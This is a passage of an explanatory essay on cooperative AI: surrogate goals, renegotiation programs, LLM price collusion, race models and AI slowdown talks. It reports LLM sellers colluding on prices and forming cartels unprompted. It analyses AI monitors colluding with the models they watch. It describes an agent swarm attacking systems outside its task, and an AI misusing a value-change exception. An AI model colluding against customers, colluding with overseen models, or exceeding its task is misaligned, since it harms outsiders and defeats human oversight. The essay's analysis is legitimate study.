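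These results are encouraging for such old models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. However, the models could only give in or refuse. In a real dispute, a target could also counter the threat, such as by running positive advertisements against a smear campaign, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. The experiment also left out the threatener, who would have to inspect the AI and believe the results of that inspection.

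### Renegotiation programs

Another type of safe Pareto improvement uses programs that read each other's code. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It contains a default program, which sets its owner's demands.
2. It reads the other side's program. If that is not a renegotiation program, it follows its default.
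3. If both are renegotiation programs, it works out what would happen if both followed their defaults.
4. If that outcome is wasteful, it proposes a Pareto improvement. If the two proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

In the example with 100 units, each side's default might be to demand 60. Both programs would then propose the milder conflict, and each side would get 20 instead of 0.

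The improved outcome can still involve conflict. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs, A and B, negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. A demands a 50% share, while B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but then each tries to take over without using a doomsday device.

### When both sides would choose this

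A safe Pareto improvement benefits both sides if both adopt it, but each side must also want to adopt it. A side may worry that if it announces its willingness to soften a conflict, its rival will bargain harder, whether or not the rival also adopts the improvement.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a player never expects to do worse by turning its program into a renegotiation program. Both players must commit independently, without first seeing the other's choice, and their programs must be able to read each other completely. Each player must also believe that the other won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, meaning that if renegotiation fails, the other's program will treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would have treated the default inside it.

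These conditions don't prevent moral hazard. In the example with 100 units, suppose both sides expect to renegotiate and so demand 60 a third of the time. Neither can do better by refusing to renegotiate, because refusing wouldn't change the other side's demands. Yet each side averages 46.7, less than the 48 it would get without renegotiation.

DiGiovanni distinguishes two standards that a party's demands might have to meet before its rival will take part. Under participation independence, a party demands the same whether or not its rival takes part. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known in advance that its rival would not take part. If a party in the example raises its chance of demanding 60 from 20% to one third for every rival, it meets only participation independence. Under foreknowledge independence, the chance would stay at 20% and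 the average at 48.8. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether this stricter standard is necessary, but it is the only one of the two that makes both sides better off in this example.

The two sides must also agree on which safe Pareto improvement to use. This is called the selection problem. If both have demanded 60, A could propose a 60–40 split in its own favour and B could propose the reverse. Either split would improve on a fight, but the proposals don't match, so the original dispute starts again.

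DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a partial solution. Two AI assistants, A and B, are arranging a meeting and can choose from three time slots. The first is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If they choose different slots, there is no meeting and both get 0.

Each program lists the outcomes it would accept instead of failure. A's list includes outcomes that give B exactly 1, since B could have got 1 by agreeing to A's favourite slot. B's list includes outcomes that give A exactly 1 for the same reason. The third slot is on both lists, so each side gets at least 1. In general, this method guarantees each side at least the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome (one where neither side can do better without the other doing worse). The proof assumes that neither side expects its rival to punish it for adding these outcomes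 to its list.

In the example with 100 units, the guarantee is 40 each. If demands didn't change, the average would rise to 49.6. But a side that demanded 60 would be sure of getting at least 40, so it would have no reason to demand less. If both always demanded 60, both would always get 40. If the sides could agree on any split, including 100–0, the guarantee would fall to 0. It would then help only if conflict left a side worse off than complete surrender, as a devastating war might.

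DiGiovanni acknowledges that the published version of the program can be exploited in a similar way, because it offers the fallback even to a rival that renegotiates aggressively. He suggests offering the fallback only to rivals that don't bargain harder because of it. But each side would then have to verify what its rival would have demanded in other circumstances, which is harder than verifying what it demands now. He hopes that surrogate goals might avoid this problem, because the rival could check only the change to the AI's goals.

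Oesterheld identified a more basic gap in the argument for these schemes. Showing that a scheme improves on the parties' default strategies doesn't show that they should choose it over every other strategy. Softening conflict might raise A's average from 48 to 48.8, but A might do better by publicly binding itself to demand 60 and getting B to yield. One response is to look for schemes that improve on any strategy a party might start with, as DiGiovanni and colleagues do. Another is to adopt the surrogate goal first and then make all other bargaining decisions.

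Finding a suitable scheme can also be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study schemes that rely on commitments the parties can check afterwards. In some cases they found efficient methods for deciding whether a safe Pareto improvement exists, but they proved that the problem is computationally hard in others.

### How AIs could lose the option

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help. His April 2026 agenda for CLR is about the risk that an earlier mistake will prevent this. An early AI, or the people in charge of it, might hastily make a crude commitment that leaves no room for renegotiation.

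The order of decisions may matter too. If an AI adopts a surrogate goal before it sets its demands, it has a reason to keep them moderate, because it will care about the threats they provoke even if it knows those threats would be harmless to its owner. The danger arises when someone who doesn't share the surrogate goal sets the demands first, expecting any resulting threats to target that goal instead of what they care about.

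A sensible safety rule could also accidentally rule out surrogate goals. Developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs had killed everyone who could give that approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. But developers would need to word the exception carefully, because an AI with bad values might use it to justify other changes.

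CLR plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and whether they look for alternatives before making an irreversible choice. It also wants to persuade AI companies to keep such improvements possible and to prepare AI systems to help with the research. DiGiovanni reported in April, based on informal experience, that current models were mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about the subject, even with a lot of background material, but could help with some tasks. He expected that the range of useful tasks might soon grow quickly.

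DiGiovanni is wary of training models on the results, because this could make them put off commitments that would help both sides. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reported that the group was building a test of how well models understand and reason about safe Pareto improvements. It also said a staff shortage was holding the work back, and announced a four-week online course in August to train more people.

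## Cooperation among AIs at the expense of others

A deal that prevents conflict between two AIs can still harm people who had no part in it. The definition of cooperative skill covers only the parties to an interaction. Dafoe and colleagues describe two ways others can lose. In exclusion, the cooperating parties benefit while outsiders lose trade, influence or safety. In collusion, parties that should compete with or check each other work together instead, as when students share answers in an exam.

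The prisoner's dilemma fits a cartel as well as it fits an arms race. Suppose the two rivals are shops, "arming" means cutting prices and "holding back" means keeping them high. Each shop gains by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does, and a conditional commitment would let them keep prices high. The payoff table leaves out the customers, who would pay those prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation says there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion, so an AI that gets better at one will probably get better at the other.

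### AI sellers that keep prices high

The best evidence of AI collusion comes from pricing software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that simple learning programs learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one program cut its price, its rivals punished it by temporarily cutting theirs, and then prices gradually returned to their high level.

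German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) adds that margins rose when both competitors had the software but not when only one did. That points to collusion, since software that was merely better at setting prices should have raised its owner's margins even when the competitor lacked it.

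Language models can do the same without a long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two AI sellers compete for 300 rounds. They told each seller to maximise long-term profit, did not mention collusion, and let the sellers communicate only through their prices. When they repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in 2026, the average price was 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the 1.92 that a monopolist who owned both firms would have charged.

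The AI sellers kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. In a test with the earlier model GPT-4, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the seller then set substantially higher prices. The same caution would be desirable in an AI that advised a nuclear-armed state.

Lee tested whether sellers that use different models also collude. Four firms set prices for 200 rounds. They used cheap models from four companies, and the models did little or no step-by-step reasoning. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times. In the table, 0% means the profit expected under competition and 100% means a monopolist's profit. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05.

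| Sellers | Share of the extra monopoly profit | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT sellers made little money because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying, not because they competed. Similarly, in 2011, two simple bots on Amazon ended up offering a biology textbook for $24 million.

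Under Lee's demand formula, if all four sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, their combined profit rises by 0.48 per round, but customers lose 0.66, for a net loss of 0.18.

Mixing models did not reliably prevent this. Mixed markets averaged 31% of the extra profit and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The market with one seller of each kind was much more competitive, but that difference was not statistically significant after Lee corrected for the number of comparisons. In mixed markets, Gemini started with the highest price and earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. A regulator who blamed the firm that led prices up could therefore miss the firms that profited most.

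Collusion is fragile in other ways. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two patient sellers using DeepSeek-R1 kept prices 22% above the competitive level. The figure fell to 10% when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to its rival's past prices. It was 36% with three patient sellers, but only 3% with five.

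*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that the agents' set-up also affects prices. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and revised their strategy every 25 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

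Collusion is easier when the parties are patient, few in number and well informed about their rivals, and the same conditions help arms control. Transparency raised cooperation between programs that read each other's code, and it also helps sellers avoid competing. A regulator can respond by limiting what sellers' AIs see, but anyone who wants rival states to cooperate has to let those states' AIs see more.

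AI sellers can also collude openly. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels in a simulated auction, though nobody had told them to. Open collusion is easier to prosecute because antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and sellers that merely react to each other's prices may never make one. The US Justice Department insists that its existing rules cover new technology, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

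### A safety pact or a cartel

Outsiders may see a cartel in an agreement that its members consider arms control. In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow down AI development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging," according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the companies' sincerity, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

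A slowdown would make customers wait longer for better AI, but they may still be better off overall if the race endangers everyone. Judging whether they would be requires estimating the danger, and the companies that know most about it also have a financial interest in the answer. The terms of the pact would provide some evidence of their motive. A limit on the most dangerous research, with outside inspectors, would fit a safety motive unless it also covered prices or only newcomers would struggle to meet it.

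### Plots, alliances and people left out

Any member of a group that plans to seize power might inform on the others. If a plot needs ten people and each has an independent 10% chance of informing, it has about a 35% chance of staying secret. If AI helped the plotters find reliable partners and cut each person's chance of informing to 1%, the plot would have about a 90% chance of staying secret. Forethought takes this danger seriously but argues that better coordination would also help the rest of society resist, and notes that tyrants have long tried to stop people from networking.

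Reliable commitments could also let two powerful states end their rivalry by dominating a third. Suppose A, B and C are dividing 100 units, and any two can overpower the third. If A and B agree to take 50 each, C gets nothing. But C can offer A 60 to change sides and keep 40. B can then make C a better offer, and so on. No division is safe from such an offer, so each state has some protection because the other two can't trust each other. If A and B can bind themselves permanently, C loses that protection.

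C might then attack before the alliance forms, for the same reason that Fearon's declining state attacks a rising one. If two great powers built an AI together to make their decisions, every other country would face this problem. Both powers would check that the AI treated them fairly, but nobody would have to check that it treated other countries fairly.

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that if AIs cooperate with each other much better than with people, humans may "get left behind as trading partners and as decision makers". Suppose an AI can get a payoff of 3 from a deal with another AI whose commitment it can verify. A human offers the same deal but has a 30% chance of breaking it, which would leave the AI with nothing. The human's offer is worth 2.1 on average, so the AI chooses the other AI even if it has no ill will towards people.

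Who is harmed depends on whom the AIs serve. If they faithfully represent their principals, those principals share in the gains, and people and countries without good AI delegates lose out. If the AIs pursue their own goals, their cooperation can come at everyone else's expense.

### AIs that check each other

Many plans for keeping AI safe require AIs not to cooperate with each other. In these plans, one AI watches another for misbehaviour, or searches for its faults, and reports what it finds to people. Dafoe explained that an AI should find it hard to coordinate with monitors that were trained differently, because their faults may differ from its own.

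Suppose three AI monitors each miss 10% of misbehaviour, and their misses are unrelated. Then 0.1% gets past all three. But if there is also a 5% chance that all three collude with the AI they are watching, about 5.1% gets through. Adding a hundred more monitors would not bring this below 5% if they would collude too. Preventing collusion would therefore reduce the misses far more than making each monitor better at spotting misbehaviour.

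The pricing experiments suggest that such collusion might not require a plot or even a message, since the sellers kept prices high just by responding to each other. The experiments don't show how often monitors would behave this way, because monitors have a different task and developers can reward them for reporting faults. Hammond and colleagues call for tests of which safety methods are most vulnerable to collusion.

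AIs that could resolve any conflict among themselves could also resolve the conflicts of interest that make them useful as checks on each other. This is a serious difficulty for the super-cooperative AGI hypothesis. Dafoe thinks it is probably one of the biggest downsides of research on cooperative AI from a safety perspective, but he still favours the research because he considers global coordination so important.

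### Is more cooperative skill good on balance?

Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large, widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to make people better off overall, and they give three arguments for this.

The most direct argument is that cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, whereas harm to others is only a side effect. But the side effect can be larger than the benefit, as it was for the customers in Lee's market. The argument therefore depends on the skill being widely shared. Customers might force prices back down if they also had AIs that could bargain together.

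They also expect gains in coercive skill to cancel out, as when two chess players both train hard and end up evenly matched, while gains in cooperation add up. They admit the argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats, they point to nuclear deterrence, which has made leaders more careful. That has been true so far, but one failure could outweigh decades of success.

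They argue from history that larger cooperative groups have tended to outcompete smaller, parasitic ones, from single cells to animals and from tribes to states. But a group's success in competition is weak evidence of its members' welfare. In the same interview, Dafoe said that the median person's health and welfare probably declined for a long time after the agricultural revolution, which made much larger societies possible.

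Dafoe compares cooperative skill to trade. Two parties who start trading may drop their former partners, but those partners can look for another role in the world economy, and he thinks virtually everyone benefits eventually. Wiblin raises farm animals as a counterexample. Cooperation has made humanity richer, yet some people argue that the suffering in factory farms outweighs all the human gains. Wiblin considers this an unusual case because pigs and cows can't negotiate. Dafoe accepts it as an example of exclusion and a possible warning for humans.

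The example shows where the analogy fails. Trade helps a weak party that owns something others want and can refuse to hand it over. A poor country can usually do this, but a pig can't, and better cooperation among its owners doesn't change that. If AIs could take what humans own more easily than they could buy it, humans would be closer to the pig's position. Enforced rights, rather than other parties' skill at making deals, would then protect them.

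### Choosing which tools to build

If cooperative skill can be used for both good and harm, developers might try to advance the safer parts first. The Cooperative AI Foundation compares this to introducing seat belts before fast cars, but says nobody has a clear answer yet about what the seat belts would be. *Cooperative AI*, a forum post by a newcomer to the field, argues that other AI research is producing the risky skills anyway, so the field's job is to encourage the beneficial ones.

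Dafoe and colleagues suggest favouring non-binding communication, which an agent can ignore if it does more harm than good, and contracts that need several parties' consent. Both suggestions make sense against extortion but don't help against collusion. The members of a cartel all consent to it, and the customers in the auction could not protect themselves by ignoring the sellers' chat channel.

Forethought addresses collusion more directly, proposing to select tools that favour defence. It expects people to build coordination tools anyway, so careful developers who start early can influence which versions spread. It sees low potential for misuse in open tools that help groups reach decisions and in widely available tools that look for weaknesses in an institution's rules. The second kind could also show a plotter which weakness to exploit, so Forethought wants everyone to have it.

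Openness is a sensible test for cooperation tools, because conspirators need secrecy much more than the public does. Tools for confidential negotiation and inspection would help most with arms races, but they fail this test. Forethought still favours carefully developing some confidential tools, though it admits that it doesn't know which parts of the field are best. One compromise would be to keep the parties' secrets but publish the fact that they are negotiating, the subject and any final agreement. That much publicity would thwart a price-fixing ring or a coup plot while still allowing a treaty.

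The choice is harder because firms could be using these tools to collude before governments use them to disarm. Forethought expects diplomats to adopt them later than businesses, which have a clear commercial incentive. It thinks confidential monitoring in particular will need government or philanthropic money, because the upfront costs are high and many people would benefit without paying for it.

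## Whether the ability could arrive before the AI race is decided

Governments may not have long to adopt AI systems that could help them cooperate. The race to build advanced AI is the arms race that most needs stopping, and any AI capable of stopping it would be a product of that race. If one state gains a decisive strategic advantage before governments adopt these systems, it will have little need to bargain.

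Early in the race, neither side knows who will win, so both have a reason to accept equal limits, though they lack good ways to check compliance. Stronger AI may later make checking easier, but by then one side may be clearly ahead and have less to gain from a deal.

Delaying all advanced AI by a year would hold back the AI that could help with a treaty as well as the AI that could give one side a decisive advantage. The delay would therefore help only if people used it for work that doesn't depend on stronger AI, such as diplomacy or developing hardware that enforces limits on its own use. Engineers in 2025 expected that hardware to take several years.

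### How a race wears away caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race, which a journal published in 2016. It works as follows:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *m*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI.
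4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and that all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *t*, its chance of winning rises by *t*/*m*. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases lowering its safety only makes a disaster more likely by *t*. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *m*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, all teams choose complete safety.

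When *m* and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and get 0.25 on average. If both took full precautions, each would get 0.5 on average, but either could then gain by taking fewer. This is a multiagent trap much like the prisoner's dilemma.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader bases its safety level on its lead over the second team. When the lead is small, the second team could overtake by dropping some precautions, so the leader drops enough of its own to make overtaking too dangerous to be worthwhile. With *e* at 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.1.

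The formulas give these chances of disaster when *m* is 1, so that dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability:

| | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

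More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With *m* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because the winner among more teams is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

In this model, knowing who is ahead does harm, which weakens the hope that transparency will stop the race. But the teams learn about each other's capability, not each other's precautions, and they have no way to make a binding deal. If they could commit to full safety on condition that the others did too, knowing who was ahead would do much less harm.

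Even then, a bitter rival that knew it was behind would have no reason to sign, because with enmity at 1 it gets 0 whether the leader wins safely or causes a disaster. The leader would have to offer it a share of the benefits, which would in effect lower its enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and a cooperatively skilled AI might help with all of these. The percentages are only illustrations, since a real race lasts for years and teams can change course.

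### A prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust

Teams in this model can choose only how carefully to race. Katzke and Futerman consider whether a state should race at all. For the sake of argument, they assume, as the case for racing does, that superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about survival. They argue that even then, racing is self-defeating for three reasons.

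Rivals might attack the data centres before the project was finished. Spies might also steal the AI, which would end the leader's advantage. If security were good enough to prevent theft, rivals would have more reason to attack.

A state that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Only a very sudden leap in ability would give the state a decisive advantage, and such a leap would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the AI. The few people in charge of an AI that could defeat foreign armies could probably also overthrow their own government. If the United States won the race in order to protect its democracy, those people might end that democracy.

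Some researchers conclude that each state would prefer mutual restraint to winning, which makes the race a trust dilemma. They also think a treaty would need little enforcement, because fear of the consequences would deter cheating.

In one example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligent AI if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It therefore builds one. If verification reduced the chance of China building one to 5%, the United States would do better to wait.

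But this assumes that a state wants only to survive. It may also want to win, as in the original prisoner's dilemma, where mutual restraint was worth 3 and arming alone was worth 5. If a disaster is worth 0, restraint is better than racing alone only when racing has more than a 40% chance of causing disaster. A government that put the chance at 10% would race even if it were certain its rival would not. Whether the race is a trust dilemma therefore depends on how dangerous leaders think it is and how much they want to win. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

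Another objection concerns what a treaty would cover. Katzke and Futerman agree that general controls on AI are unlikely to work, but they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI because it would need enormous data centres. They concede that more efficient training, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder. There also may not be a separate project to ban, because in 2026 the work that seems most likely to lead to superintelligence is happening inside companies that sell AI to the public.

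Their argument still shows one way the race could change without new technology. If leaders on both sides came to believe the danger was high enough, inspection and talks would have a much better chance. Distrust would then be the main obstacle, as analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* think it already is.

### Whether to build cooperative skill early

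Developers have some influence over which abilities AI acquires first. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that he would like cooperative skill to come early. If technical ability came first, new inventions might disrupt societies faster than they could adapt, with their cooperation problems still unsolved. Building benchmarks for cooperative skill is one way to invest in it, because researchers tend to improve whatever a good benchmark measures. He also thinks the field should spend a significant share of its effort on checking that its work is beneficial.

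According to Dafoe, Christiano and Shulman agree that AGIs must be able to cooperate, but see less need to invest in this ability because they expect it to come as a by-product. Shulman's own remarks in 2024 support only part of this, because he thought rivals would struggle to check each other's AIs while one side was ahead. The race would be decided during that period, so the ability could arrive by default but too late.

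Dafoe attributes a third position to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though he said he couldn't speak for them. On this view, an AI that is superhuman at materials science but socially naive is safer, because people can manage it more easily and it is less able to outwit them. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, which Katzke and Futerman quote, Yudkowsky proposed dealing with the race through an international moratorium, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. Governments would have to agree to the moratorium without help from advanced AI.

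An incident in 2026 gives some support to both positions that differ from Dafoe's. A swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the agents acted like a fanatically devoted collective and sacrificed themselves for the group. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6–12 months. Teamwork evidently can emerge without special investment, and it can make AIs harder to control. But agents with a shared aim have no commitment problem to solve, so the incident is little evidence of whether rival states' AIs could make a deal.

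Christiano and Shulman's position looks strongest for skills that customers will pay for, such as drafting contracts, which models already do well in simple games, and weakest for tools needed mainly by rival governments, such as treaty sensors and sealed auditors. Yudkowsky and Soares should also be less worried by those tools than by a brilliant AI negotiator, because the tools require little social skill.

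### The pace in late 2026

It is uncertain how much time remains. The evaluation group METR measures AI progress by "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Another year at that rate would bring it to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

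Progress on tasks that require judgement is slower. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model more easily when a computer can check its answers immediately. It may take years to find out whether a treaty works, so AI could become superhuman at AI research well before it is good at diplomacy. This strengthens the case for Dafoe's benchmarks, which would let developers check at least some cooperative skills quickly.

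AI is also speeding up the race. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study of Anthropic by METR, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. If the process continues until AI does all the research, it could become full recursive self-improvement, in which each AI builds a better successor without human help.

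The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, has made its forecasts earlier. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By the group's November update, every author expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They gave AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

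Others doubt that benchmarks reveal so much about AI's ability in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's measure with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If ability in real work also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of only about 18 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so the delay would be longer.

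ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions changed the doubling time of AI time horizons by less than 10%, although the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. The economist's objection that experiments need scarce computing power is also unresolved. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to, but still considers runaway acceleration "far from inevitable", partly because computing power could become a bottleneck.

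Given these disagreements, estimates range from about a year to several years. Anyone planning to wait for AI to solve the commitment problem would need the longer estimates to be right, because the hardware for checking compliance with a treaty might not be ready until late in the decade.

### Pauses and talks

On September 12, 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for slower AI development (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It had also paused some training for two weeks in August.

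OpenAI's September pause shows that a leading company can stop when it is alarmed. But the pause lasted 11 days, about a tenth of the time METR's measure takes to double, and it did not depend on any rival pausing too. In terms of the race model, OpenAI raised its own safety level but did not change its rivals' incentives.

Amodei proposes coordination in three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on limits with their governments' support, and democratic governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research. By November he was proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. But he still rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want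 authoritarian states to build advanced AI first (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Governments have made a modest start on cooperating over AI. Two days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, Campbell (2026) judged in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but saw an opening for cooperation on its worst risks. The outcome was close to this forecast. ABC News reports that the two countries set up a channel for talks on AI's risks and benefits and scheduled a further exchange for November. They also established a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, but neither country accepted a limit on what it could build.

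A limit could be hard to negotiate with a bitter rival that knows it is behind. Amodei wants to slow down while keeping both the American lead and the restrictions on exports to China. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib therefore wants the United States to be ready to throttle trade to bring about a mutual deal. This threat would work only if China believed that complying would end the pressure. An American offer to share the benefits of AI, or to let China catch up under agreed limits, would address China's objection more directly, but the United States would have to give up some of what it is racing for.

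### What could help now

Human evaluators may be the most useful existing tool. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, who could check from the inside whether it keeps a promise to slow down. METR's study of Anthropic came close to the sealed audit that researchers imagine for AI. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that these details could help other developers move faster.

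This makes the trade-off between transparency and security easier to manage without any new technology. But the evaluators can't erase their memories, and readers have to trust their conclusions. China would have little reason to trust an American group's verdict on an American company. Each country could send evaluators to the other, but those evaluators would learn things that could help their own country catch up.

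The incident hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if one country's AI agents attacked the other's networks without orders, but not deliberate cheating. Satellites and chip records can already help find the largest data centres, so an early agreement might start with those and leave smaller sites for later.

Current AI is most useful where neither side has to trust the other's system. An AI mediator like the Habermas Machine could suggest wording for officials to accept or reject. Each government could also privately use its own AI to look for trades that both sides would accept and to check a draft treaty for loopholes before signing. The AI labour now speeding up AI research could also work on tamper-proof chips and sensors for verifying treaties, though it would shorten the design work more than the manufacturing. Companies in a race have little reason to spare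 AI labour for this, so governments would probably have to pay for it.
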